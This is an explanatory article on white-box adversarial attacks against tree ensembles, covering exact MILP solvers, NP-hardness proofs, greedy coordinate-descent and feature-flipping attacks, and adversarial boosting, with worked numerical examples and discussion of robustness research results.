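# Heuristic and greedy white-box attacks on boosted trees and random forests

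## Tree ensembles, adversarial examples and the exact answer

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are gradient-boosted trees and random forests. Both are used mostly on tabular data, where each row is a case (a loan application, an e-mail, a patient) and each column is a feature of it. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as routine tools, especially in finance. Other models now rival them. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. But the boosted trees ran much faster than the networks and did best on data with heavily skewed features.

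Some of these uses attract people who want the model to be wrong. A spammer who rewrites a few words until a filter lets the message through has found an adversarial example, a changed version of an input that the model puts in a different class. The original message is the victim input, x0. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's trees, thresholds and leaf values. Few spammers have that access, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) assumed it in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* to measure how fragile the model is, regardless of what a particular attacker knows.

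### Trees, scores and a small example

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number ("is feature a at most 4?"). The input follows one branch if the answer is yes and the other if it is no, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble runs the input through all its trees and adds up the numbers from the leaves it reaches to get a score. The sign of the score gives the predicted class.

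Boosting and random forests differ mainly in training. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the sum so far, while a random forest trains its trees separately and averages them. Averaging only divides the score by the number of trees, so the sign stays the same. In some forests each tree votes for a class, which is equivalent to leaf values of +1 and −1. Many boosted models pass the sum through an increasing function before comparing it with a cutoff (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*), which is equivalent to using a different cutoff on the raw sum. For models with more than two classes, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the problem to two classes by combining the trees of the current class with those of one target class and flipping the signs of one group's leaf values.

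The example ensemble has three trees and two features, a and b, each between 0 and 10. Its seven leaves are labeled P to V.

| Tree | Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | a ≤ 4 | −2 |
| 1 | Q | a > 4 | +1 |
| 2 | R | b ≤ 6 | −1 |
| 2 | S | b > 6 | +3 |
| 3 | T | a ≤ 7 and b ≤ 3 | −1 |
| 3 | U | a ≤ 7 and b > 3 | +2 |
| 3 | V | a > 7 | +2 |

The victim input is x0 = (2, 2), that is, a = 2 and b = 2. It reaches leaves P, R and T, so its score is −2 − 1 − 1 = −4 and its class is negative. An attack succeeds if it finds an input with a positive score.

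### Measuring the change

An attack is better the less it has to move x0. The four usual measures of this distance are L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The L0 distance is the number of features that changed, which is 2 for a move from (2, 2) to (4, 3). For the same move, the L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 2 + 1 = 3. The L2 distance is the straight-line length, √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, which is 2.

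Each distance favours a different sort of attack. Minimising L0 changes very few features, but possibly by enormous amounts. Minimising L∞ favours small changes to many features, because a second change adds nothing to the distance unless it is larger than the first. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that L∞ is useless on yes-or-no features because every attack has distance 1. Every distance except L0 also depends on the features' units, so experimenters commonly rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 before comparing datasets.

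With a distance fixed, the attacker's problem is

minimise ‖x − x0‖ over all inputs x that the model puts in a different class from x0.

The smallest distance to an adversarial example is the minimal perturbation, r*. An exact solver is guaranteed to find r*, while a heuristic attack returns a valid adversarial example that may not be the nearest.

### Boxes and leaf tuples

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. This does not work on tree ensembles, because the gradient of their score is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds, where the score jumps. For example, moving x0 from (2, 2) to (2.5, 2.9) crosses no threshold, so the input reaches the same three leaves and the score stays at −4.

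The flat pieces are boxes. The inputs that reach a given leaf satisfy every test on the path to it, and each test limits one feature from one side, so these inputs form a box with one interval per feature. For leaf U, a ranges from 0 to 7 and b from just above 3 to 10. A leaf tuple is a choice of one leaf from each tree. The inputs that reach all its leaves also form a box, the overlap of the leaves' boxes, and the score is constant inside it.

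This makes it easy to find the point of a box nearest to x0, which is one part of the attacker's problem. The attacker can handle each feature separately. If x0's value already lies in the box's interval, it stays the same. If it is too high, the attacker lowers it to the interval's upper end; if it is too low, the attacker raises it to just past the lower end. The box limits each feature independently, and none of the four distances can grow when a single feature's change shrinks, so the smallest change on every feature gives the smallest distance overall. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding this point takes time proportional to the number of features.

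An input with a = 4 exactly still reaches leaf P, so the attacker must go slightly past 4, and the distance 2 is a limit that no successful attack attains. Kantchelian and colleagues overshoot by 0.0001, while Calzavara and colleagues use the smallest step that the computer's number format allows. The distances below leave out the overshoot.

For a single tree, the attacker can find the exact answer by computing the nearest point of each leaf's box, discarding the leaves of the original class, and keeping the closest point. With several trees, the attacker has to choose one leaf from each tree so that all the boxes overlap. The example ensemble has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 leaf tuples, but four are empty, which leaves eight valid ones. P with V would need a ≤ 4 and a > 7, which rules out PRV and PSV. S with T would need b > 6 and b ≤ 3, which rules out PST and QST.

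| Leaf tuple | Box | Score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | a ≤ 4, b ≤ 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRU | a ≤ 4, 3 < b ≤ 6 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| QRT | 4 < a ≤ 7, b ≤ 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| QRU | 4 < a ≤ 7, 3 < b ≤ 6 | +2 | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| PSU | a ≤ 4, b > 6 | +3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| QSU | 4 < a ≤ 7, b > 6 | +6 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| QRV | a > 7, b ≤ 6 | +2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
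| QSV | a > 7, b > 6 | +6 | 2 | 9 | 6.40 | 5 |

Five tuples have a positive score. The nearest under L∞ is QRU, which x0 enters just beyond (4, 3), so r* = 2. QRU is also the nearest under L1 and L2, but not under L0, because PSU and QRV each need a change to only one feature. Reaching QRU requires changing a and b together. Raising only a past 4, or only b past 3, improves the score from −4 to −1 but does not change the class.

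To check whether a tuple is valid, it is enough to check that its boxes overlap in pairs. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a common region. On any one feature, every interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right, so every interval extends beyond that starting point, and a point slightly to the right of it lies in all of them. The same argument applies to each feature. It does not apply to shapes in general, since the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no point in common. Because tuples can be checked this way, an attacker can replace a search through infinitely many inputs with a search through a finite list of tuples.

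The list can be very long. One boosted model in the same paper's experiments, trained on the HIGGS particle-physics dataset, has 300 trees of depth 8. That allows up to 256 leaves per tree and up to 256³⁰⁰ tuples, a number with more than 700 digits. Most of these tuples are empty, and the number of valid ones stays manageable when there are few features. With d features, K trees and n leaves per tree, Chen and colleagues bound the time for an exact search by a multiple of (2Kn)^d. An exact search is therefore feasible with two features but hopeless with the 784 pixels of a small image.

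### Why no fast method always works

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a tree ensemble can encode 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "u or not v or w". No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and one exists only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

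The encoding gives each logical variable a feature, which counts as true when it exceeds 0.5. Each clause becomes one tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. For "u or not v or w", it is the path where u is false, v is true and w is false. With 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path holds −13 and every other leaf holds +1. If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the score is +13. If it breaks at least one, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. So an input with a positive score exists exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution, and anyone who could always find such inputs quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the same device, encoding a logical formula as a random forest to show that a related explanation problem is hard. The problem is to find a set of features whose change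 can flip the class and from which none can be dropped.

The 3-SAT proof shows that finding *any* input of the other class can be hard. A real attacker usually has one already, since any correctly classified message from the other class will do, and wants one closer to the original input. This is also hard. Wang and colleagues study ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test. Finding the most favourable score for these ensembles is trivial because the attacker can set each feature separately, but deciding whether the class can change within a given L1 or L2 distance is NP-complete. It is hard because the attacker faces a knapsack problem. Crossing each threshold uses up some of the allowed distance and adds a certain amount to the score, and the attacker has to pick the best set of crossings that fits within it.

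Under an L∞ constraint, each feature can change by the full allowance regardless of the others. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to compute the exact L∞ robustness of stump ensembles efficiently. The L0 case is also easy for stumps, because an attacker can rank the features by how far each can shift the score in the attacker's favor and change the top ones. Neither shortcut works for deeper trees, because a single leaf may depend on several features.

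Calzavara and colleagues train "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. Within that budget, a change to one feature can affect only one tree, so checking L∞ robustness takes polynomial time, although L1 and L2 remain NP-hard. In the example ensemble, the closest such thresholds are 3 apart (4 and 7 on a, 3 and 6 on b), so the property holds only for budgets below 1.5, which is less than the distance of 2 to the nearest adversarial example.

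*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that a related problem is hard even to approximate. Its features are binary, and its objective adds a penalty for missing the desired output to a penalty for changing the input. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for additive trees can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best. The paper leaves continuous features open. All these results are for the worst case, and practical models such as spam filters are not built to encode 3-SAT. Kantchelian and colleagues suggested that ensembles from ordinary training might be easy to attack in practice, and built an exact solver to find out.

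### What the exact solver encodes

Their solver rewrites the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each distinct threshold test gets a 0/1 variable, so the example ensemble needs four, for a ≤ 4, a ≤ 7, b ≤ 3 and b ≤ 6. Each leaf gets a variable that equals 1 if the input reaches it, which adds seven more. One group of constraints keeps the tests consistent (if a ≤ 4 holds, a ≤ 7 must hold). Another lets each tree use exactly one leaf and ties that leaf to the tests on its path. One more constraint requires the class to change. With each leaf's letter standing for its variable, it is −2P + Q − R + 3S − T + 2U + 2V ≥ 0. The distance is also linear in the test variables, because they fix the interval each feature lies in and the nearest point of every interval is known in advance.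 For L∞, the program minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in each feature. A general-purpose solver then branches on the 0/1 variables and discards branches that cannot beat the best solution so far. The program grows in proportion to the model, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020), solving times range from about a hundredth of a second to more than an hour per input.

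### Bounds from above and below

When the exact solver is too slow, one can still bound r* from above or below. A heuristic attack gives an upper bound because it finds an actual adversarial example, and r* is the smallest distance to any such example. In the example ensemble, an attack that only raises b would push it past 6, reach PSU and find an adversarial example at an L∞ distance of 4. This is a valid upper bound, but the true value is 2, so the attack's optimality ratio is 4/2 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the attack had found the optimum.

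A verifier instead proves that no adversarial example exists within some radius, which gives a lower bound on r*. The simplest version of the method in Chen and colleagues picks the leaf within the radius that is most favourable to the attacker in each tree, then adds up the leaf values without checking whether one input within the radius can reach all of those leaves. If the total still has the original sign, the radius is safe. For x0 and L∞, any radius up to 2 leaves tree 1 at −2 and tree 2 at −1, while tree 3 can rise to at most +2. The total is never above −1, so r* is at least 2, and here the bound is exact. Wang and colleagues extend the method to the other distances, where the bound tends to be looser. Under L1, leaf Q is 2 away and leaf U is 1 away, but reaching both at once requires a distance of 3. Just beyond radius 2, the simple check allows both leaves and can no longer rule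 out an attack, so it proves only that r* is at least 2, although the true value is 3.

On real models, the two bounds usually leave a gap. For a 20-tree boosted model of diabetes data, with features scaled to between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues report an average L∞ distance of 0.064 from an attack that uses only the model's outputs, 0.049 from the exact solver and 0.042 from their verifier. Even without the exact distance, the two bounds limit how far the attack can be from optimal. If an attack finds an L1 distance of 4 and the verifier proves a lower bound of 2, the attack's optimality ratio is at most 2 (in the example ensemble, the true ratio is 4/3).

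A heuristic attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a large distance may mean that the attack searched badly. This affects one of the best-known results in the area, in which Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that all the models classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had test errors of only 0.25% and 0.20%, yet were the easiest to fool under all four distance measures. The distances for the tree ensembles and the linear models are exact minimums. Those for the neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary come from heuristic searches, which can overstate the minimum distance but never understate it. The tree ensembles' disadvantage against the linear models is therefore reliable, but some of their disadvantage against the neural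 network may reflect a weaker attack on the network.

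## Coordinate descent with symbolic prediction

For cases where the exact solver is too slow, Kantchelian and colleagues built a greedy attack that uses coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time. At each step, the attack finds the single feature whose change moves the score furthest towards the other class and makes that change, repeating until the class flips. It targets only the L0 distance, which counts changed features regardless of how much they change. Greedy steps suit this distance well because each one adds at most one changed feature. The only earlier attack on tree ensembles that the researchers knew of was a genetic algorithm for disguising malicious PDF files. Unlike genetic algorithms, coordinate descent has no settings to tune.

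The loop works on any model. Kantchelian and colleagues, in their comparison of seven kinds of model, also ran it on the neural network and the curved-boundary support vector machine, where each step had to try every value on a grid. A tree ensemble needs no grid, because its score changes only at thresholds. Feature a in the example ensemble has thresholds at 4 and 7, so trying the values 2, 5 and 8 gives every score that changing a alone can produce.

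A plain search would build one candidate input for each such value of each feature and run every candidate through all the trees. Much of this work is unnecessary. For instance, Tree 2 never tests a, so its output is the same for all three values. Symbolic prediction finds the same best change in a single pass through each tree.

### One pass through a tree

Ordinary prediction sends one input down a tree to one leaf. Symbolic prediction sends down a symbolic instance, which stands for every input that differs from the current one in at most one feature. The symbolic instance carries a list of the tests it has had to satisfy so far, and it has four operations:

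- *IsFeasible* takes a further test and checks whether any input with at most one changed feature could satisfy it together with all the tests on the list.
- *Update* adds a test to the list.
- *IsChanged* checks whether the list rules out the current input, so that some feature has to change.
- *GetPerturbation* returns the feature that has to change and the interval of values it may take.

At each internal node, the algorithm calls *IsFeasible* on the node's test and on its opposite. If both are feasible, it copies the symbolic instance, updates one copy with the test and the other with its opposite, and follows both branches. If only one is feasible, it skips the other branch. At a leaf, it calls *IsChanged*. If nothing has to change, the current input already reaches this leaf, so the algorithm records nothing. Otherwise, it records the feature to change, the interval its value must fall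 in, and the leaf value.

A branch can be infeasible because its tests contradict each other, as a ≤ 4 and a > 7 do. More often it is infeasible because reaching it would require changing two features. Tree 3 of the example ensemble has no such branch, but it would if another test, b ≤ 3, split its leaf V (a > 7) in two. From x0 = (2, 2), reaching the half with b > 3 would require changing both a and b, so the algorithm would skip it. It would still visit the half with b ≤ 3, because b = 2 already satisfies that test.

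Stopping early saves more work in deeper trees. In a complete tree of depth 4 where no path tests the same feature twice, the current input goes through four tests. Reversing any one of them uses the single permitted change, so only one path to a leaf remains. The algorithm therefore records four of the 16 leaves and visits ten of the 15 internal nodes. If a path tests a feature more than once, the algorithm can reach more leaves, because a feature that has already been changed can take different values further down.

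### The attack on the example ensemble

From x0 = (2, 2), the three trees give four records. For each record, subtracting the value of the leaf that x0 currently reaches in the same tree from the recorded leaf value gives the change in the score.

| Tree | Feature and interval | New leaf | Current leaf | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a above 4 | Q (+1) | P (−2) | +3 |
| 2 | b above 6 | S (+3) | R (−1) | +4 |
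| 3 | b above 3 | U (+2) | T (−1) | +3 |
| 3 | a above 7 | V (+2) | T (−1) | +3 |

The attack then adds up the records across trees. For any new value of a feature, each tree either has exactly one record whose interval contains that value or keeps its current leaf, so the sum of the matching records is the exact change in the ensemble's score. A simple way to compute these sums is to sort the interval endpoints along each feature and keep a running total. On feature a, the total is +3 above 4 and rises to +6 above 7, where trees 1 and 3 both change leaves. On feature b, it is +3 above 3 and +7 above 6.

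The largest gain is +7, so the attack moves b past 6. The score goes from −4 to +3, and the attack stops after one step. The resulting example is optimal in L0, since any adversarial example must change at least one feature. It is poor by the other measures, since it lies in PSU at an L∞ distance of 4, twice the optimum.

That distance assumes that the attack sets b just past 6. The L0 objective doesn't require this, since every value of b from there to 10 gives the same score and the same L0 distance. Setting b to 10 would give an L∞ distance of 8. Choosing the near end of the interval is sensible because it doesn't increase the L0 distance, but the attack still cannot reach the L∞ optimum at QRU, which requires changing both features.

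Suppose the model needed a score above 4 to assign the positive class. Moving b past 6 would bring the score only to +3, so the attack would need a second step, starting from the new input with fresh records. Moving a past 7 would now gain +3 instead of the +6 it would have gained at the start, because tree 3 already gives +2. Moving a just past 4 would also gain +3, and either change would bring the score to +6. The attack has to recompute the gains after each step because changing one feature can alter the gain from changing another.

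The loop is not guaranteed to end. If the input is still in its original class and no single change improves the score, the attack can cycle between inputs without ever flipping the class. Any fast attack that starts from x0 alone must sometimes fail to find an input of the other class, because finding one is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general.

### Running time

In an ensemble of K balanced trees with m internal nodes each, every path has about log m tests. Each internal node supplies at most one threshold, so the plain search has about Km candidates. Running one candidate through the ensemble takes about K log m comparisons, so the total number of comparisons for one step of the attack is proportional to K²m log m.

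Symbolic prediction visits each of the Km nodes at most once. At each visit it may copy the list of tests, which has at most log m entries, so the pass through the trees takes time proportional to Km log m. There is at most one record per leaf, or about Km in all. Sorting these records takes longer than the pass, so the whole step takes time proportional to Km log(Km).

The boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked has 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 4. If every tree is complete, each has 15 internal nodes and the model has 15,000. The plain search needs 15,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 60 million comparisons to choose one feature. Symbolic prediction needs at most 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 operations to copy lists and about 15,000 × 14 = 210,000 to sort the records. The total is 270,000, about 220 times fewer than the plain search. If no path repeats a feature, there are 4,000 records to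 sort and the total falls below 110,000.

In Kantchelian and colleagues' formulas, both running times are polynomial in the size of the model, so the improvement is not exponential, although they call it that. The ratio of the running times is K log m / log(Km), which is roughly the number of trees, reduced somewhat by the ratio of the logarithms. For this model, the improvement is a factor of about 290.

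A plain search could reduce that factor by keeping a list of the trees that test each feature and rerunning only those. If the 15,000 tests were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel would appear in about 19 trees, and the search would need about 1.1 million comparisons, only four times as many as symbolic prediction. Boosted trees tend to test a few informative pixels far more often than the rest, so in practice the list would eliminate fewer comparisons.

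An earlier version of the paper used a cruder routine that tries one fixed step on every feature. It follows the current input down each tree, and wherever the step would push the tested feature across the threshold, it compares the predictions on the two sides. With a step of 3, the routine would test a = 5 and b = 5 on the example ensemble, find a gain of +3 for each, and miss that moving b past 6 is enough on its own. Symbolic prediction considers every interval and needs no step size.

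### Adversarial boosting

The attack's speed mattered most for training. Kantchelian and colleagues wanted to make a boosted model more robust by training it on adversarial examples as it grew, which they call adversarial boosting. They tested the method on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images.

Before adding each tree, they attacked the current model once from every training image. The attack had a budget of 28 pixels, which they judged too few to make a 2 look like a 6. Here it tries to push the score as far towards the wrong class as the budget allows, instead of stopping when the class flips. They then added the altered images, with their correct labels, to the original ones and trained the next tree on the combined set. They replaced the altered images in every round, so the training set never exceeded 24,000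 images, although 1,000 rounds produced more than 11 million adversarial examples.

Attacking 11.9 million images, at up to 28 steps each, takes as many as 330 million searches for the best single feature. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that the exact solver is too slow for this job. At an hour per image, it would take about 1,350 years.

The hardened model needed deeper trees, with a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4, to reach an acceptable error rate. Its test accuracy was no lower than the ordinary boosted model's. It was slightly higher, but that difference means little, since the ordinary model's error of 0.25% is only about five of the 1,990 test images.

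Hardening changed the model's robustness a great deal. Under L0, the hardened model became the hardest to fool in the comparison, ahead of the support vector machine that had led before, but under L1, L2 and L∞ it became easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model.

The hardened model's gain under L0 is less certain than its losses under L1, L2 and L∞. The exact solver was still searching on this model after a day on a six-core machine, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it the greedy attack's answer as a starting point, let it run for an hour, and reported the best solution it found. The distances for the hardened model are therefore upper bounds on r*, while those for the ordinary model are exact. The losses are certain because the true distances cannot be larger than the reported ones. Under L0, a longer search might have found adversarial examples with fewer changed pixels, which would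 reduce the gain.

The earlier version of the paper provides firmer evidence for the L0 gain. In it, the researchers retrained the whole model 60 times, each time adding a new batch of adversarial images with at most 10 pixels changed. They generated more than 700,000 images in total. The exact solver still worked on these models, though it took up to several hours for the later ones. The first few rounds made the model easier to fool, but by the end a typical attack had to change 30 pixels, up from 8 at the start. Robustness fell under the other three distances in this experiment too.

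Kantchelian's doctoral thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, describes the adversarially boosted model as five times less susceptible to evasion than ordinary tree ensembles. That figure can only refer to L0, since the model lost robustness under other distances.

The reason hardening against one distance weakens a model under the others is not settled. One plausible explanation is that hardening makes the model's decision depend on many pixels, so a few large changes are no longer enough to alter it. Using more pixels and deeper trees also puts more thresholds near any given image, and an attacker who may change every pixel slightly can cross many of them at once. A reviewer of Kantchelian and colleagues' paper asked whether combining several distances in one objective would avoid the trade-off, but the published experiments do not test this.

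Training against L∞ attacks does not guarantee robustness to L0 attacks either. Wang and colleagues computed exact L0 robustness for ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist L∞ changes. On the same task of telling 2s from 6s, an attacker could make the model misclassify 26% of the test images by changing one pixel per image. On a dataset of diabetes patients, changing one feature was enough to cause an error in every case.

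The reviewers' main complaint was that all the evidence came from MNIST. One suspected that boosted trees are fragile on images because they rely on a few pixels, and wondered whether they would be as fragile on data with fewer, more equally useful features. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) later tested adversarial boosting on three tabular datasets, covering incomes, wine quality and credit-card defaults. Its attacker follows rules suited to each dataset, such as adding up to $2,000 to a person's capital gains, and each change uses up part of a budget. The possible changes were few enough to try them all, so *TREANT* replaced the greedy attack with an exhaustive one. Its results therefore apply to adversarial boosting with a stronger attack than the original used.

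Calzavara and colleagues measured performance by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the two classes. On the wine data, ordinary boosted trees lost more than a quarter of their ROC AUC when the attacker had half the largest budget. Adversarially boosted trees scored 0.79 at that budget and 0.73 at the full one. On the credit data, adversarially boosted trees fell from 0.75 at the smallest budget to 0.62 at the largest, while the paper's own method, which accounts for the attacker at every split, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Adversarial boosting therefore helps outside image data, but it protects less as the attacker gets stronger. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this partly to its training objective, which lowers the average error over the original and altered examples and so does not guard against the worst case.

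*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) presents a different defence that does give an L0 guarantee, against an attacker who can change at most b features. It splits the features into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each. Each feature belongs to only one group, so the attacker can affect at most b trees, and the other b + 1 form a majority. The vote is safe if those unaffected trees are right. A budget of 28 pixels would require 57 trees that each see about 14 of the 784 pixels, which makes it hard for each tree to be accurate.

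### How close the answers are to the optimum

Kantchelian and colleagues do not report an optimality ratio for the greedy attack. In the earlier version of their paper, they say only that the attack finds an adversarial example of good quality in less than a second. They could have measured the ratio for the ordinary boosted model and the random forest, because they had exact L0 distances for both on the same 100 images. On the hardened model, the solver started from the attack's answer, but they do not report how much the solver improved it within the hour.

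No later paper appears to have filled this gap. The comparison of attacks by Zhang and colleagues covers L1, L2 and L∞ but omits this attack. Some later papers report timings for a method called "kantchelian", but these aren't necessarily timings of coordinate descent. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), for example, the name refers to the exact solver.

For ensembles of stumps, the ratio is known to be 1 because the greedy attack changes the same features as the exact L0 method for stumps. Any shortfall must therefore come from deeper trees.

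## Greedy flipping of binary features

Many security models use only yes-or-no features, such as whether an e-mail contains a particular word. An attacker can only flip such a feature from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so an attack is a choice of which features to flip. The L0 and L1 distances both equal the number of flips, and the L2 distance is the square root of that number, so an attack that is best under one is best under all three.

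The number of ways to choose which features to flip is finite but far too large for an attacker to try every one. A spam filter with 200 word features allows 19,900 ways to flip two of them, 1.3 million ways to flip three, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to flip ten.

The problem remains hard in theory when features are binary. The 3-SAT encoding gives each feature only two meaningful values, and it can be adapted to forests whose trees only vote. With 13 clauses, for example, each clause gets a tree that votes +1 if the clause holds and −1 if it fails, and 12 more trees always vote −1. The score is 13 − 12 = +1 if every clause holds and 12 − 1 − 12 = −1 if one fails, so finding an input with a positive score still means solving 3-SAT.

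### Ranking the features once

The quickest greedy attack gives each feature a weight, sorts the features by weight and flips them in that order until the class changes. On a linear model, where the weight is how far a flip moves the score towards the other class, this finds the fewest flips possible. Each flip changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the ranking stays correct as features are flipped.

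*Gradient Correlation*, a 2018 study by Fuyong Zhang and two colleagues, attacked support vector machines (SVMs) this way. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the training examples on either side. The attack sorts the features by the size of the score's gradient, then works down the list, flipping each feature if doing so helps. For a linear SVM, the gradient is the list of weights. For an SVM with a curved boundary, the gradient changes with the input, but the attack still sorts the features only once.

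The study tested whether an ensemble of SVMs is harder to evade than a single SVM, measured by the number of features the attacker has to change. An ensemble might be harder to evade because averaging many models spreads the weight more evenly over the features, so the attacker has to flip more of them. On a spam filter with 200 word features, ensembles of 100 SVMs, each trained on half the features, were harder to evade when the attacker had more than about 30% of the training data from which to build a copy of the model. They were easier to evade than the single SVM when the attacker had less of the data or had to train the copy on a separate set of e-mails.

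In 2020 Fuyong Zhang and three co-authors presented an attack on tree ensembles in which every feature and every tree's output takes one of two values. The attacker either reads the model or trains a substitute and attacks that. A separate group, whose first author is also named Zhang, describes the method as an L0 heuristic that assigns an empirical weight to each feature. That group gives no formula for the weights and does not say whether the attack updates them after a flip.

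Fuyong Zhang's group reported that random forests can be even easier to evade than single SVMs or SVM ensembles, whether or not the attacker can read the model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) cites the work for much the same conclusion.

For a linear SVM with a known score, the sorted attack gives the minimum number of flips, so if a heuristic needs fewer flips on the forest, the forest is easier to evade on that input. The comparison is less certain for an SVM with a curved boundary, where the sorted attack is itself only a heuristic.

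### Recomputing the gains

In a tree ensemble, the effect of a flip can depend on earlier flips, which a fixed ranking doesn't account for. Suppose the score is −5, plus 4 if at least one of p and q is 1, plus 3 if r is 1, and the victim input has all three at 0. Flipping p or q alone raises the score by 4, and flipping r alone raises it by 3. An attack that ranks the features by these gains flips p, then q, then r, but flipping q doesn't change the score. Once p is flipped, the gain from q is 0 and the gain from r is still 3, so an attack that recomputes the gains flips r next and makes the score positive in two flips, the minimum possible.

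Kantchelian and colleagues' coordinate descent recomputes its gains in this way and uses symbolic prediction to reduce the computation in each round. But recomputing helps only when the relevant features give some gain on their own. Suppose the score is −3, plus 4 if u and v are both 1, and plus 1 if w is 1. Two small trees can represent this model, one testing u and then v, and the other testing w. The victim input again has every feature at 0.

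| Step | Gain from u | Gain from v | Gain from w | Flip | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | w | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | u | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | +4 | −1 | v | +2 |

The greedy attack uses three flips, but flipping only u and v gives a score of +1, so the optimum is two flips and the optimality ratio is 1.5. No flip improves the score at step 2, so the attack succeeds only because it makes a flip anyway. A version that stops when it cannot improve the score would end there without an adversarial example.

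Undoing unneeded flips at the end repairs the attack here, since undoing w leaves the score at +1, but it doesn't always work. Suppose the score is −19, plus 20 if u and v are both 1, plus 2 for each of ten other features that is 1. Flipping u or v alone doesn't raise the score, so the greedy attack flips the other ten one by one and reaches +1. Undoing any one of them would bring the score back to −1, so the repair removes nothing. Flipping just u and v would have been enough, so the optimality ratio is 5. With n such features instead of ten, and the constants adjusted to match, the ratio is n/2, so no fixed limit on the ratio holds for all models.

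An exact solver easily solves the model of u, v and w. The formulation adds a variable L for the leaf worth 4 points, requires L ≤ u and L ≤ v, and minimises u + v + w subject to −3 + 4L + w ≥ 1 (scores are whole numbers, so a positive score is at least 1). Even if the variables can take fractional values between 0 and 1, the optimum is u = v = L = 1 and w = 0, which immediately proves that two flips are the minimum. The solver succeeds because the constraints link the leaf's 4 points to both of the flips needed to reach it.

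Fuyong Zhang and co-authors also wrote an integer program for their binary models, which they report is about four times faster than the general MILP. The speedup is useful, but a problem that takes the MILP an hour would still take about 15 minutes.

### Ties and cycles

If three features have to change together, a greedy loop may never finish. Let the score be −3, plus 4 if u, v and z are all 1. From the all-zero input, every flip gains 0. A loop that breaks ties by taking the first feature in the list flips u. Every flip still gains 0, so the loop flips u back, returns to the all-zero input, and repeats this forever. This cannot happen if the rule has only u and v, because once u is 1, flipping v gains 4.

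Breaking ties at random avoids the endless loop but can be slow. If the model has d features and only these three matter, the search needs d + 1 flips on average to succeed. That is four flips for a model with only these three features and 201 for a model with 200. Many of the flips change features that have no effect, and the attack has to undo them afterwards.

Allowing each feature to flip only once also guarantees that the loop ends after at most d flips, but the attack can't undo an early mistake until a clean-up at the end. The attack could also test several flips together. Testing every pair of features would solve the example with u and v, and testing every triple would solve this one, but with 200 features there are about 1.3 million triples to test in each round.

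An attacker who can read the trees can do better, because the path to a leaf shows which features have to change together. The attacker can treat all the flips needed to reach one leaf as a single move. In the example with u, v and w, the move to the 4-point leaf gains 2 points per flip, while flipping w gains 1, so a greedy attack that compares gains per flip correctly chooses that move first.

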